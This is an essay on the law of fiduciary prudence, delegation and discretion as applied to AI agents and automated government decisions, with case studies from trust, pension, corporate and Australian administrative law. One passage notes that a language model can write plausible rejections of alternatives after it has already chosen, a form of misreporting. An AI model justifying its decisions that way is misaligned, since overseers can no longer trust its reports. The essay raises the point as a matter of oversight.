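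Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that courts can begin imposing fiduciary duties without new legislation. Judges have long decided from the facts whether a relationship is fiduciary, and Marks would have them look at how a company markets and designs its system, how the system presents itself and how people rely on it. The cases range from systems that companies sell as advisers or therapists to systems that were never presented as having any authority but that users trust anyway. The duty would fall on the deployer, cover only what the system undertook to do and apply despite any disclaimer in the standard terms.

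Genasci Smith and colleagues are more doubtful about the courts, because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent, and users don't control the companies behind their software. The two arguments partly concern different doctrines, since courts can find a fiduciary relationship without finding an agency relationship. Still, waiting for courts to decide case by case would leave companies uncertain about their duties for years.

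Greenwood prefers contracts and points to companies that sell software to law firms. Many of these companies agree to act as a law firm's confidential agent, because the firm might otherwise lose the legal privilege that protects its clients' communications. Institutions that buy AI agents could demand similar terms. Ordinary consumers have much less bargaining power, and a provider that writes its own duties can make them narrow.

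Earlier proposals to make online platforms "information fiduciaries" attracted objections that also apply here. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in 2019 that a company's directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, who may profit from conduct that harms users. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that finance and healthcare companies already manage such conflicts, and that duties to clients and patients sometimes override those to shareholders. Marks thinks the earlier proposals instead failed because people don't delegate a defined task to a social network as they do to an adviser.

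Another objection is that developers are too remote. A company that trains a general model may supply it to thousands of businesses and know nothing about a travel website's commissions. The website is much better placed to prevent that conflict, which favours Marks's focus on deployers. But a deployer usually can't detect or remove a preference the model acquired in training, so there is a case for giving developers a narrower duty covering what they control.

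Under ERISA, a person is a fiduciary of a pension plan "to the extent" that they exercise discretion over the plan's management or assets, or give it investment advice for a fee. Genasci Smith and colleagues use this division of responsibility as a model for their proposal. A company that only licenses software to a plan is probably not a fiduciary, but by providing a service it becomes a party in interest, so the plan has to show that the company's fees are reasonable. If the company also runs the agent and decides which investments the agent may choose, it may well be a fiduciary itself. Section 406 would then forbid it from using that discretion to put the members' money into funds that pay it a commission.

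## The duty of care and the prudence of a decision

A trustee with no conflicts of interest can still choose investments carelessly. The duty of care covers such carelessness, and for trustees and pension fiduciaries the standard is usually called prudence. Courts judge prudence by how the fiduciary made the decision and what they knew or should have found out at the time, not by how the investment turned out.

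Suppose two trustees each put $1 million of trust money into the same company's bonds. One reads the accounts, compares several other bonds and works out how much the trust could afford to lose. The other buys on a tip from a friend. If the company collapses, the first trustee probably isn't liable and the second probably is, although both lost the same amount. The second trustee is just as careless if the company prospers, but then the beneficiaries have no loss to recover.

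According to the official comment in Colorado Revised Statutes' *Reviewing compliance*, "Trustees are not insurers". Under New Hampshire General Court's *Reviewing Compliance*, a trustee's failure to match a market index is not evidence of a breach. Federal courts take a similar approach to pension plans. The Department of Labor's proposed rule, *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026), quotes a 1990 appeal decision stating that the duty "requires prudence, not prescience".

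This approach suits software in one respect, because a gate runs at the moment of decision and can save exactly what the AI agent had available, including prices, documents and the version of the model. A reviewer will need that copy because data providers revise their figures. The reviewer should also be wary of asking a newer model whether the decision was sensible, since its answer may depend on hindsight if its training data covers a crash that came after the decision.

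### From approved lists to the whole portfolio

The American standard goes back to a Massachusetts case of 1830. A man named McLean had left $50,000 in trust to provide an income for his wife, with the capital to go to Harvard College and Massachusetts General Hospital after her death. The trustees invested in shares of manufacturing companies. The shares fell, and the college and hospital wanted the surviving trustee to make up the loss, arguing that such shares were unsafe because they put the capital at risk.

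In *Harvard College & Massachusetts General Hospital v. Amory*, Judge Putnam replied that government debt and mortgages could lose value too: "Do what you will, the capital is at hazard." A trustee had to "observe how men of prudence, discretion and intelligence manage their own affairs", considering both the likely income and the safety of the capital. Putnam also described an investment that would be imprudent despite an excellent record of income. A company might pay large dividends under a charter due to expire at about the time the widow was likely to die, leaving nothing for the college and hospital after she had received the dividends.

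Trust law later acquired firmer rules. Some states published "legal lists" of approved investments, and the law ruled out whole categories, such as second mortgages and new ventures. A gate could have applied a legal list with a single lookup. But the lists became outdated, according to the official comments in the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995). Long-term bonds, once thought ideal for trusts, proved vulnerable to inflation, and investors came to see shares as normal rather than too risky.

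The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, a model statute that most US states have adopted, abolished categories of forbidden investments. A trustee may buy any type of investment, and a court assesses each one as part of the whole portfolio, because an investment that is risky on its own can make a portfolio safer.

For example, suppose a portfolio's yearly return has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a common measure of risk. The trustee moves a tenth of the money into a commodity fund with a standard deviation of 20. If ρ is the correlation between the two, the new portfolio's standard deviation σ is given by

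σ² = (0.9 × 10)² + (0.1 × 20)² + 2ρ(0.9 × 10)(0.1 × 20) = 85 + 36ρ

If the two returns are unrelated, ρ is 0 and σ falls to about 9.2, even though the commodity fund is twice as risky as the original portfolio. If they mostly rise and fall together, with ρ at 0.9, σ rises to about 10.8. Software can do this arithmetic instantly, but ρ is an estimate from past prices, and correlations between investments often increase in a crash, so someone has to decide how far to trust the estimate.

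Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The Maine comments contrast a trust supporting an elderly widow of modest means with one accumulating money for a rich young heir. The same σ could be too high for the widow's trust and too low for the heir's.

Some of the Act's requirements are easier to check. For example, a trustee must make a reasonable effort to verify relevant facts. The comments cite a 1977 California case in which trustees lent money on a second mortgage over undeveloped land without getting the land appraised, and accepted an unaudited financial statement. The court held them liable for the losses. An automated check could have blocked the loan until an appraisal and audited accounts were on file.

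### Can a trustee delegate to an AI system?

Trust law used to forbid trustees to delegate investment decisions. Section 9 of the Act reversed this. West Virginia Code's *Delegation of investment and management functions* follows it closely, and requires a trustee to use reasonable care, skill and caution in three tasks:

- selecting the agent;
- setting the scope and terms of the delegation, consistent with the trust's purposes;
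- periodically reviewing what the agent does.

A trustee who does all three is not liable for the agent's decisions. The agent owes the trust a duty of reasonable care to comply with the terms.

Palkowski, in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, argues that a trustee can likely delegate to an AI system as an agent under this section if the trustee investigates the system beforehand, limits what it may do, keeps control of major decisions and reviews its performance and updates. The Act doesn't define "agent", and Palkowski found no state or federal statute that bars AI systems from the role. Courts reviewing a delegation concentrate on whether the trustee chose, instructed and supervised the agent properly. Palkowski accepts that trustees may struggle to show that they chose a system carefully if nobody can explain how it works.

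The argument is plausible for the trustee's side of section 9. Palkowski also mentions the agent's duty of care, but doesn't explain how software could owe it without being a legal person. Colorado's version, *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 15-1.1-109*, raises the same problem. An agent that accepts a delegation submits to the jurisdiction of the state's courts, but a model can't accept a delegation or appear in court.

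If an AI system acted outside its terms and lost $2 million, a trustee who had followed all three steps would not be liable, and neither would the software. The beneficiaries would need another claim, perhaps against the developer. But Section 9 releases the trustee when somebody else takes on a duty to the trust, so a court would have good reason to refuse the release if nobody had.

A trustee can avoid this by delegating to a company that runs the AI system and accepts the duty. The difference between a company and a model is especially clear in Kansas, where the Kansas Legislature's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (2019) requires a fiduciary to inquire into an investment agent's experience, past performance, professional licensing and insurance against errors. A software licence that disclaims all responsibility would not be enough, so someone should read the contract before anyone connects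 the system to the trust's accounts.

The trustee could instead use the software as a tool and remain liable for every decision. Greenleaf Trust's *Trustee's Duty to Delegate* (2023) notes that some common actions with a trust's portfolio do not count as delegation under the Act. Palkowski's precautions would still be sensible, since a court would probably ask similar questions about a trustee who relied on a tool.

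Either way, the review has to be genuine. ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), a law firm essay, describes a hypothetical adviser who nominally supervises 10,000 AI-managed accounts. If the adviser spent 1,800 hours a year solely on reviewing them, each account would get about 11 minutes a year.

### An endowment's terms as checks

Charities and colleges have a parallel rule for their endowments. Rhode Island's version, in Trellis' *Delegation of management and investment functions*, requires the institution to act in good faith and take the same three steps with the care of an ordinarily prudent person in a like position. In Georgia's version, on Counsel Stack, the outside agent also owes the institution reasonable care.

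Suppose a college delegates management of its $80 million endowment to a firm whose AI agent proposes each investment. The college's investment committee writes five terms that a gate can test.

| Term | What the gate tests | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted assets | The type of investment is on the committee's list | The agent kept to its terms | Whether this investment suits the college |
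| Risk limit | The whole portfolio's estimated standard deviation is at most 11 points after the purchase | The portfolio is within the limit, if the estimate is right | Whether the estimate and the limit are sensible |
| Review date | The committee recorded a review in the last 90 days | The committee recorded a review on time | Whether anyone asked difficult questions |
| Documents consulted | The agent opened the current accounts, fee schedule and withdrawal terms before making its proposal | The agent had the information | Whether the information affected the choice |
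| Alternatives recorded | The file lists three other funds, with fees and a reason for rejecting each | The file contains a comparison | Whether the other funds were serious candidates |

If the committee misses its review, for instance, the gate can use these checks to refuse new purchases until the committee catches up. The first two terms also protect the college against some large mistakes, regardless of how the agent reasons.

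But an investment can pass all five and still be a bad idea. Suppose the college needs $4 million next year for a new laboratory, and the agent proposes to put that money into a private credit fund, which lends to companies outside the public markets. Private credit is on the list, the estimated risk is low, and the agent has opened the withdrawal terms. Investors can withdraw every quarter, but the fund can limit total withdrawals to 5% of its value each time.

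Money Talks News' *Trump’s Labor Department Is Opening Your 401(k) to Private Equity* (2026) reports that withdrawal limits of about 5% are typical. In early 2026, investors in one such fund asked to withdraw 41% of its value. If such a fund divided the 5% in proportion to the requests, a college that asked for its $4 million would get about $490,000 that quarter. The agent had opened the document containing the limit, but the failure was that nobody connected the limit with the laboratory.

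The committee could add a sixth term requiring any money the college needs within two years to be in assets it can sell within a week. That would be a good rule, and a gate could apply it easily. But someone would have to think of it first, and there will be other connections that nobody has thought of.

### A complete file and a poor decision

The Department of Labor's proposal contains several examples of this problem. In one, a company's human resources director pays for a ratings service and chooses a highly rated fund for the company's pension plan. The director buys class R2 shares, although the plan is investing enough to qualify for class R6, which is identical except for its lower fees. The ratings cover whole funds, so they don't show the difference in fees. If the two classes charged 0.8% and 0.3% a year, the mistake would cost members $50,000 a year on a $10 million investment.

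In another example, a fiduciary compares a target date fund, which moves from shares to safer assets as its investors approach retirement, with an index of large American companies. The file contains a benchmark, as it should, but this one is a poor measure of how well the fund does its job. In the Department of Labor's view, the facts don't show prudence in either example.

A gate could catch the first mistake by looking up every share class of the chosen fund. It could catch some versions of the second by comparing the types of asset in the fund with those in the index. Each fix again covers a mistake that somebody has already described.

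Language models make the problem worse because they can produce a full file with little effort. A person who wrote up five rejected funds had probably spent at least an hour thinking about them. A model can write five plausible rejections in seconds, and can do so after it has made its choice. A full file, which was never proof of careful thought, is therefore weaker evidence of it now.

The institution can test the agent's use of the documents more directly. A tester could change one important fact in a copy of the file, such as making withdrawals yearly instead of quarterly, and rerun the decision several times. If the recommendation and reasons stay the same, the agent may not have used that fact. One unchanged answer is weak evidence, since the fund might be the best choice either way, so the tester should try a range of facts, including some that ought to rule the fund out. This resembles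 the test for the influence of a commission, except that here the tester hopes to find an effect.

### Prudent compared with whom?

According to the Maine comments, a prudent trustee behaves as other trustees in a similar situation would. The law compares professionals with prudent professionals and amateurs with prudent amateurs. It is tempting to turn this into a formula. If *x* is the percentage of a fund's money in shares, *m* is the average among similar funds and *s* is their standard deviation, a gate could require

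|*x* − *m*| ≤ 2*s*

With an average of 60% in shares and a standard deviation of 8 points, the gate would accept anything from 44% to 76%. A college with 35% would fail, although it might have good reason to be cautious if it planned to spend a third of its endowment within two years. A college with 60% would pass even if its committee had never discussed the matter.

The result also depends on which funds someone chooses to count as similar. The Supreme Court has told lower courts to respect "the range of reasonable judgments a fiduciary may make", so being unusual isn't in itself a breach. Matching other funds isn't in itself a defence either, and if most funds took advice from the same few AI models, they might all make the same mistake and still pass the comparison.

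The standard of prudence can also change with the tools available. If most professional trustees start using AI to read every loan agreement in a portfolio, a professional who reads only a sample may eventually fall below the standard. A comparison with other funds is therefore better used as a reason to ask questions about a trade than as a condition for allowing it.

### Safe harbours

The law already turns part of prudence into procedure through safe harbours, which are sets of steps that it treats as satisfying a broader duty. This is a fair argument for automating more of the assessment of prudence. A 1979 Labor Department regulation, for example, provides a safe harbour for pension investments if the fiduciary has given "appropriate consideration" to the relevant facts and has "acted accordingly". A file can provide good evidence of that consideration, but someone must still judge whether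 the decision made sense given the facts.

The Department's March 2026 proposal is much more detailed. It covers the choice of investments for plans such as 401(k)s, in which each worker picks from a menu put together by the employer or another fiduciary. The fiduciary would have to consider six factors (performance, fees, liquidity, valuation, benchmarks and complexity) "objectively, thoroughly, and analytically" and reach a conclusion on each. The fiduciary's judgement on those factors would then be presumed prudent, and courts would owe it significant deference. Duties of loyalty would still apply in full.

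Parts of this would be simple to automate. In some of the Department's examples, choosing a registered mutual fund would be enough to satisfy the liquidity factor, which concerns how easily the plan and its members can get money out, and software can check whether a fund is registered. For most other funds, the fiduciary could rely on a written statement that the manager runs a similar programme for handling withdrawals. A gate can check that the statement exists and is recent. But the fiduciary can rely on it only if they read, critically review and understand it, in the sense of the Department's phrase "reads, critically reviews, and understands", and have no reason to doubt it. A record of how long someone had the document open would not establish that.

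The comparison of alternatives is just as hard to check by machine. The proposal requires a "reasonable number" of alternatives but does not specify a number. The fiduciaries in its examples consider three, five or six funds, and in one case a single fund already on the menu is enough. A gate that required at least three would block a choice that the Department regards as prudent.

The proposal also allows a fiduciary to rely on a carefully chosen adviser, provided that the adviser is a fiduciary too. An AI system could do the adviser's analysis, but a company or a person would have to take on the adviser's duties.

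The Department wants to reduce lawsuits against employers, and a clear procedure would probably help. Workers would benefit less if employers learned to document the procedure without doing the analysis. Money Talks News reports that in November 2026 the Government Accountability Office found the Department had not yet issued specific guidance on basics such as how to value private equity. An employer could therefore work through the valuation factor without knowing what a good answer looks like.

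The proposal may also change. The White House received the final version for review on 5 November 2026, according to HedgeCo.Net's *The Labor Department’s Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026), but the government had not released its text. On 24 November the Department separately proposed changing the rules on loyalty in choosing plan investments (Simpson Thacher, *DOL Proposes Rule To Remove References To ESG*, 2026). A plan that encodes either proposal now should be ready to replace it. Even a final safe harbour may not decide a lawsuit, because the Department describes its account of a prudent process as persuasive authority, which a judge could decline to follow.

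### The director's duty to monitor

One duty of company directors is easier to test, at least in part, because much of it consists of receiving reports and responding to them. It is named after *In re Caremark*, a 1996 case in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after an investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an adequate system for reporting problems to them.

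Delaware's Supreme Court later said that directors can breach the duty by failing to set up any reporting system or by setting one up and consciously ignoring it. The court classifies both as disloyalty because they involve bad faith, though monitoring looks much more like care.

Software could check for the kinds of board procedures at issue in a 2019 case, *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. A shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular schedule for discussing it and no procedure for managers to pass on serious warnings. The court allowed the claim to proceed.

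A company like this could program four checks. Has the board made a committee responsible for food safety? Did the committee receive its quarterly report by the due date? Did every positive test for dangerous bacteria reach the directors within, say, two days? Did someone record a response by the next meeting? Software can run these checks on minutes, emails and laboratory records, and can alert the board's chair when one fails.

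The checks can't establish whether the report covered the right dangers or whether the directors understood it. If the software automatically forwards 400 test results a month as warnings, the directors will probably miss the one that matters, even though the log will show that they received it.

The legal standard is also low, since directors are liable only for a near-complete failure or deliberate neglect. They could pass every check, be fairly safe from a lawsuit and still supervise the company badly. Before automating its reports, a board that wants to do better should decide what it needs to know. If AI agents place most of the company's trades, for example, the directors should know how many trades the gate blocked, how many of those the staff then approved, and who has changed the limits since the last meeting.

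## Discretion that a fixed rule may not replace

Prudence is hard to automate because nobody can write out everything it requires. Some legal powers are hard to automate for a different reason. When a statute gives an official a choice, the official can break the law by applying a fixed rule to every case, even if the rule is clear, sensible and easy for software to test.

### "Must" and "may"

Some official duties leave nothing to decide. *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* (McCann, 2023) gives the example of Vancouver's dog licences, which the city issues to any owner who provides the required information and pays. Software can easily do that. But if a statute provides that an official "may" do something, the official has to consider whether to do it in each case. An official who instead applies a policy mechanically has fettered their discretion, and a court can set the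 decision aside.

In the leading English case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, the House of Lords held that a ministry could have a policy as precise as a rule, as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A 1966 Act allowed the government to make grants towards new industrial equipment, and the ministry's policy was to refuse them for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders at roughly £20 each. It lost because the ministry had listened to its arguments before refusing. An automated check that rejected every claim below £25 would apply the same policy with no way to consider new arguments, so its refusals would be open to challenge.

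A language model could do better than that gate by reading the company's letter, distinguishing £4 million spent on cheap cylinders from the purchase of one cheap tool, and recommending a grant. That would largely answer the complaint about inflexibility, but the model would still not be the minister to whom Parliament gave the choice.

Ministers don't make most of these decisions personally. English courts have accepted since *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) that officials can decide in a minister's name, because the minister answers to Parliament for them. This reasoning may not extend to software. In Australia, *The new machinery of government* (NSW Ombudsman, 2021) argues that nobody can delegate a statutory function directly to a machine, although a machine can assist the authorised person.

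McCann argues that an algorithm can never exercise discretion, so institutions have to preserve discretion in the people and procedures around it. One reason given is that an algorithm contains only meanings programmed in advance, which is truer of a formula than of a current language model. The stronger reason is that legislatures often leave a question open so that caseworkers can settle it while dealing with the people affected and taking responsibility for the result. A designer who settles it in advance never meets those people, and the caseworker may feel that the computer made the decision.

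### A letter that no official had read

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court had to decide whether a computer-generated letter was a decision. According to *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018), Pintarich had filed several years of tax returns late, and in November 2014 the tax office put the debt at A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. Pintarich's accountant asked the office to use its discretion to waive all of the interest.

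An authorised officer discussed payment with Pintarich by phone, but they understood what they had agreed differently. On 8 December the officer typed some details into a template, and the computer produced a letter that went out without the officer checking it. The letter offered to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest, if he paid by 30 January 2015. Pintarich borrowed the money from a bank and paid on the last day. The office later told him that the letter was a mistake, and in May 2016 it decided to waive only part of the interest.

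Pintarich argued that the office had already used its discretion in December 2014 and couldn't use it again. Two of the three appeal judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt, but they still ruled against him. They held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had never reached a conclusion about waiving the rest of the interest, so the letter did not express a decision.

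Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that the two elements describe most decisions, but doubted that the law should require them when computers increasingly make decisions without any human mental process. He also thought it artificial to treat the payment arrangement in the letter as binding while disregarding the waiver in the same letter. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

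The majority's test protects discretion because public money can't be given away through a template letter unless an official has decided to give it away. But the recipient bears the consequences when the office fails to read its own letter. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair and thought such cases would be rare. Kerr pointed out that government departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, and his view looks stronger now that AI agents can write the letters too.

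The test can also hurt people when a computer refuses their requests. The NSW Ombudsman notes that some rights to go to court depend on having a "decision" to challenge. If a refusal involved no mental process, the person may have nothing to challenge in court, although an ombudsman can still investigate the agency's conduct.

A gate could have prevented the dispute by checking, before any letter about a waiver went out, that an authorised officer had recorded a decision and that the amounts matched. In Pintarich's case it would have found no such decision and held the letter, but the officer would still have had to decide about the interest.

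### Automated debt recovery in New South Wales

Revenue NSW collects unpaid fines for the state of New South Wales. The head of the agency may issue a garnishee order, which requires a bank, employer or other third party that owes the debtor money to pay it to the agency instead. The NSW Ombudsman began investigating after people complained that these orders had taken money from their bank accounts. Many were already in financial difficulty, and some were left with nothing for rent or groceries. They didn't know a computer was involved in issuing the orders, and the Ombudsman learned of it only during the investigation.

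Revenue NSW responded by publishing a hardship policy and adopting a minimum balance that its orders would leave in each account. Parliament later put that protection into legislation. The Ombudsman also suggested that the agency get expert legal advice on whether the automated system was lawful. Eleven months later the agency had not done so, because it believed its changes had dealt with any legal concerns. The Ombudsman then sought advice from a senior barrister, who confirmed the office's doubts about whether the automation was consistent with the statute. The Ombudsman published the advice in November 2021.

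The agency's mistake is easy to make, because a minimum balance is a good rule and software can apply it perfectly. But it is still a fixed rule. Suppose the minimum is A$500. A debtor has A$1,100 in the bank, owes A$600 in fines and has to pay A$900 in rent tomorrow. The system can take the A$600 because A$500 remains, but the debtor then can't pay the rent. An official who *may* issue an order, but doesn't have to, could wait until after payday. Improving the rule makes such cases rarer, but still leaves no one to consider them when they occur.

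The Ombudsman concluded that agencies cannot fully automate discretionary functions, because doing so would fetter the discretion or effectively abandon it.

### Treating the computer's decision as the official's

A legislature can try to solve the problem by authorising computers to make decisions. Under section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the Secretary of the department may arrange to use computer programs for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions under social security law. The law then treats a program's decision as the Secretary's own, which lawyers call deeming. Section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 is a similar provision for migration decisions.

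Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, found 35 federal statutes that let computers make decisions for an official. Most of the provisions have the same two parts as section 6A and do not distinguish discretionary decisions from others. In 2004 a government advisory council recommended that computers make final decisions only where no discretion was involved. Parliament still passed most of the provisions with little or no debate, often inside long bills about other things. Section 6A came from a 2001 bill on debt recovery.

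Deeming gives the program legal authority, and it gives the affected person a decision to challenge and an official to bring the challenge against. It might have helped Pintarich if a deeming provision had covered waivers of interest and a court had accepted that the program made the decision.

Whether deeming cures fettering is less clear. If the Secretary personally refused every late claim without reading it, a court could find that the Secretary had fettered the discretion. The objection arguably still applies when a program does the same and the law treats its refusals as the Secretary's. A government lawyer would reply that Parliament knew computers follow fixed instructions and must have accepted this when it authorised them for "any purposes". The wording of section 6A leaves room for both arguments.

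Deeming also doesn't correct a wrong calculation. Section 6A was already law when Robodebt began, and averaging people's income was still unlawful. Deeming doesn't provide reasons for a decision either, or notice that a computer made it.

Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, now treats the authority to automate a decision and the protection of discretion as separate questions. Its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for agencies that want new legislation, requires express statutory authority before a system makes an administrative decision, and a named office-holder with ultimate responsibility for that decision. It also warns agencies that Senate committees will ask whether the system might fetter a discretion. It lists decisions that need judgement, such as whether a person is "fit and proper" to hold a licence, whether they have made reasonable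 efforts, and whether something is in the public interest. An agency that wants to automate such decisions should first seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department.

New Zealand has set a firmer limit, at least in its stated policy. In *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the government announced a law that allows more automated welfare decisions, and promised to use them only "where decisions are straightforward and do not require discretion".

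### Australia's reforms in 2026

In July, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that a bill to reform Australia's disability insurance scheme would, by contrast, let computers make "evaluative determinations", defined to include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre in Sydney, had objected in May to automating evaluative decisions and to what it called hidden limits on review. Ed Santow, the institute's co-director, warned that an automated decision would be harder to challenge than a human one.

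Parliament passed the bill on 19 August (NDIS Commission, *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026*, 2026). The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) refers to protections and requirements governing how decisions are automated. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* describes the automation power as covering some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments. That sounds much narrower than exercising a discretion, and anyone relying on the power should follow the Act's wording rather than this description.

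In Australian aged care, the government removed assessors' discretion over funding. Since November 2025, assessors have interviewed people who want help at home and entered their answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, where a rules-based algorithm assigns a funding level. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* reports that the eight levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and that the government went against expert advice when it removed assessors' power to override the result. An error of one level can cost a person between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

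The rule against fettering discretion offers little protection here because the assessors have no discretion to fetter. The department defends the change by arguing that a standard method distributes limited funding consistently. Assessors who can override a score may treat similar people differently, or give more to families who argue harder.

The results have still been poor enough to cause a political revolt. The Aged Care Guide reports that internal reviewers upheld 92 of the tool's decisions and changed or set aside 132, or 59% of those they ruled on. People with a good case are more likely to ask for a review, so this isn't the tool's overall error rate. But it does suggest that assessors would often have had good reason to override the tool if they had been able to.

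In October the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees federal agencies, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the investigation did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct. The Ombudsman recommended a law to let officials replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports a harsher finding, that the department set up a legal framework without understanding important parts of it and perhaps still didn't understand them.

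The government has so far stopped short of offering an override. In July it announced that assessors could refer wrong results to the department, but the Ombudsman doubted this was enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. The Senate passed a bill to restore professional judgement, but the lower house had not passed it at the time of iTnews' July report. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, reports that in late November a Senate committee again called for an override.

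Australia still has no general statute on automated decisions, though the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended one in 2023. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a consultation that closed in January 2025, and the government assigned the department to develop a framework in 2026. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes the bill's main terms as disclosure, a human override for high-risk decisions and a fast right of review.

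Disclosure may be the most urgent of these, because people who don't know that a program decided their case are unlikely to ask whether a person considered it. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that the information regulator examined 23 federal agencies with authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so. Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) explains that from 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the federal privacy principles must describe automated decision systems in their privacy policies if the decisions could significantly affect people.

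### Trustees who decide in advance

Private trustees face a similar rule. If a trust deed gives them a discretion, they have to exercise it when the decision arises, and they can't commit beforehand to how they will decide.

Suppose the trustees of a family trust *may* pay money to any of the grandchildren. They decide to give each one £20,000 at 21 and set up software to make the payments. Five years later, one grandchild turns 21 with serious gambling debts, while another needs £60,000 for medical care. If the software pays the £20,000 without the trustees considering the matter again, they have not properly exercised their discretion. The software could lawfully send the trustees both grandchildren's files to review a month before the birthday. If the deed instead provided that the trustees *must* pay £20,000 at 21, the software could make the payment without the trustees reconsidering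 it.

Trustees must consider a payment before they sign it. In *Turner v Turner*, an English case from the 1980s, the trustees were relatives of the man who had set up the trust, and for years they signed whatever documents he gave them without considering the contents. The court held the resulting transfers invalid because the trustees had never applied their minds to the decisions. Trustees who approved an AI system's list of payments in the same way would be in a similar position.

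Under England's Trustee Act 2000, the trustees of a private trust can let an agent manage the investments, but they can't let an agent decide who receives the trust's assets. An AI system that is acceptable for managing the investments can therefore be unsuitable for deciding who receives the assets.

### Company boards and AI directors

Company law gives boards more freedom, and in the UK they may follow company agreements that limit their future discretion. In Delaware, section 141(a) of the General Corporation Law requires a company's business to be managed by its board or under the board's direction. Boards delegate most of the work to officers, who can use software to do it, but the board can't give up direction altogether.

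Delaware's Supreme Court enforced this limit in *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro* (1998). While resisting a takeover, Quickturn's board adopted a defence that a newly elected board could not remove for six months if doing so would help the bidder. The court struck it down because it took away a power that section 141(a) gave to the new directors. A board that locked its spending limits into software that no later board could change might face the same objection. Since 2024 Delaware has let companies accept some such restrictions through contracts with shareholders, but it is safer to let the current board change the gate's limits by an ordinary recorded vote.

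Section 141(b) requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI system can't hold a seat. Suppose a company has six human directors and announces that an AI system will be the seventh. Three directors and the system support a deal, and the other three oppose it. The company may report a vote of four to three, but in law the vote is tied and the motion fails. Software that checks board approvals should count only the directors who can legally vote.

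Several organisations have nevertheless announced AI board members. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, gave a program called VITAL a place on its board in 2014. The firm later described VITAL as an observer, though the human directors had agreed not to invest without its support. In 2024 the Abu Dhabi company IHC appointed a non-voting AI observer. In 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund announced that an AI system called SKAI would have a vote on its board.

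VITAL had no formal vote, but that mattered less than the directors' agreement never to invest without its support. Such an agreement gives a program a veto, and the directors give up part of their judgement. A Delaware board would do better to treat the program's view as advice and record why it followed or rejected it. Even then, section 141(e), which protects directors who rely in good faith on experts, may not apply, because it covers advice from a "person" chosen with reasonable care. The directors would be in a stronger position if an officer or outside adviser checked the program's analysis and presented it as their own advice.

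### Screening out only what is unlawful

A gate can support an official's discretion without replacing it if it blocks only options that no official could lawfully choose.

For the industrial grants, this means separating the statute's limits from the ministry's policy. The statute allowed grants only for new equipment, so a gate could have rejected a claim for second-hand cylinders. The ministry chose the £25 threshold itself, so a claim below it should have gone to an official, along with the policy and the applicant's reasons. Storing both rules in one list of "eligibility conditions" would lose this distinction, so each rule needs a label recording whether anyone has the power to depart from it.

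Automatic approvals need the same care as refusals, even though the people who benefit won't complain. A discretion to pay is also a discretion not to pay, so a program that grants every request meeting the policy needs legal authority just as much as one that refuses requests.

The order in which software presents the lawful options can also strongly influence which one an official chooses. If the software marks one option "recommended" and the official has to write a page of reasons to choose another, most decisions will follow the recommendation. A fairer design would require officials to give reasons whichever option they choose.

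### Referring the unusual cases

An agency with a million cases can't consider each one at length, so many systems handle routine cases automatically and refer the unusual ones to a person. But the system has to recognise an unusual case from the data it has. A debt collector's database might record a fine, a bank account and a balance, but not that the rent is due tomorrow.

The person affected is usually the most reliable source of that information. An agency could warn people before it acts, tell them that a computer selected their case, and send any reply containing a new fact to an official. Language models can search thousands of letters for those that mention an eviction or an illness. Letters that are hard to classify should also go to an official, because someone may lose their home if a relevant letter is missed, while checking an unnecessary referral takes only a few minutes.

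The agency also has to look for unusual cases the system missed. Suppose 300 of 10,000 applications are unusual, and the system refers 500 applications, including 240 of the unusual ones. The other 60 are among the 9,500 it treats as routine. If officials check 500 of these routine applications at random, they should expect to find about three unusual ones. Three cases are enough to reveal a problem, but far too few to measure it well or identify what the missed cases have in common.

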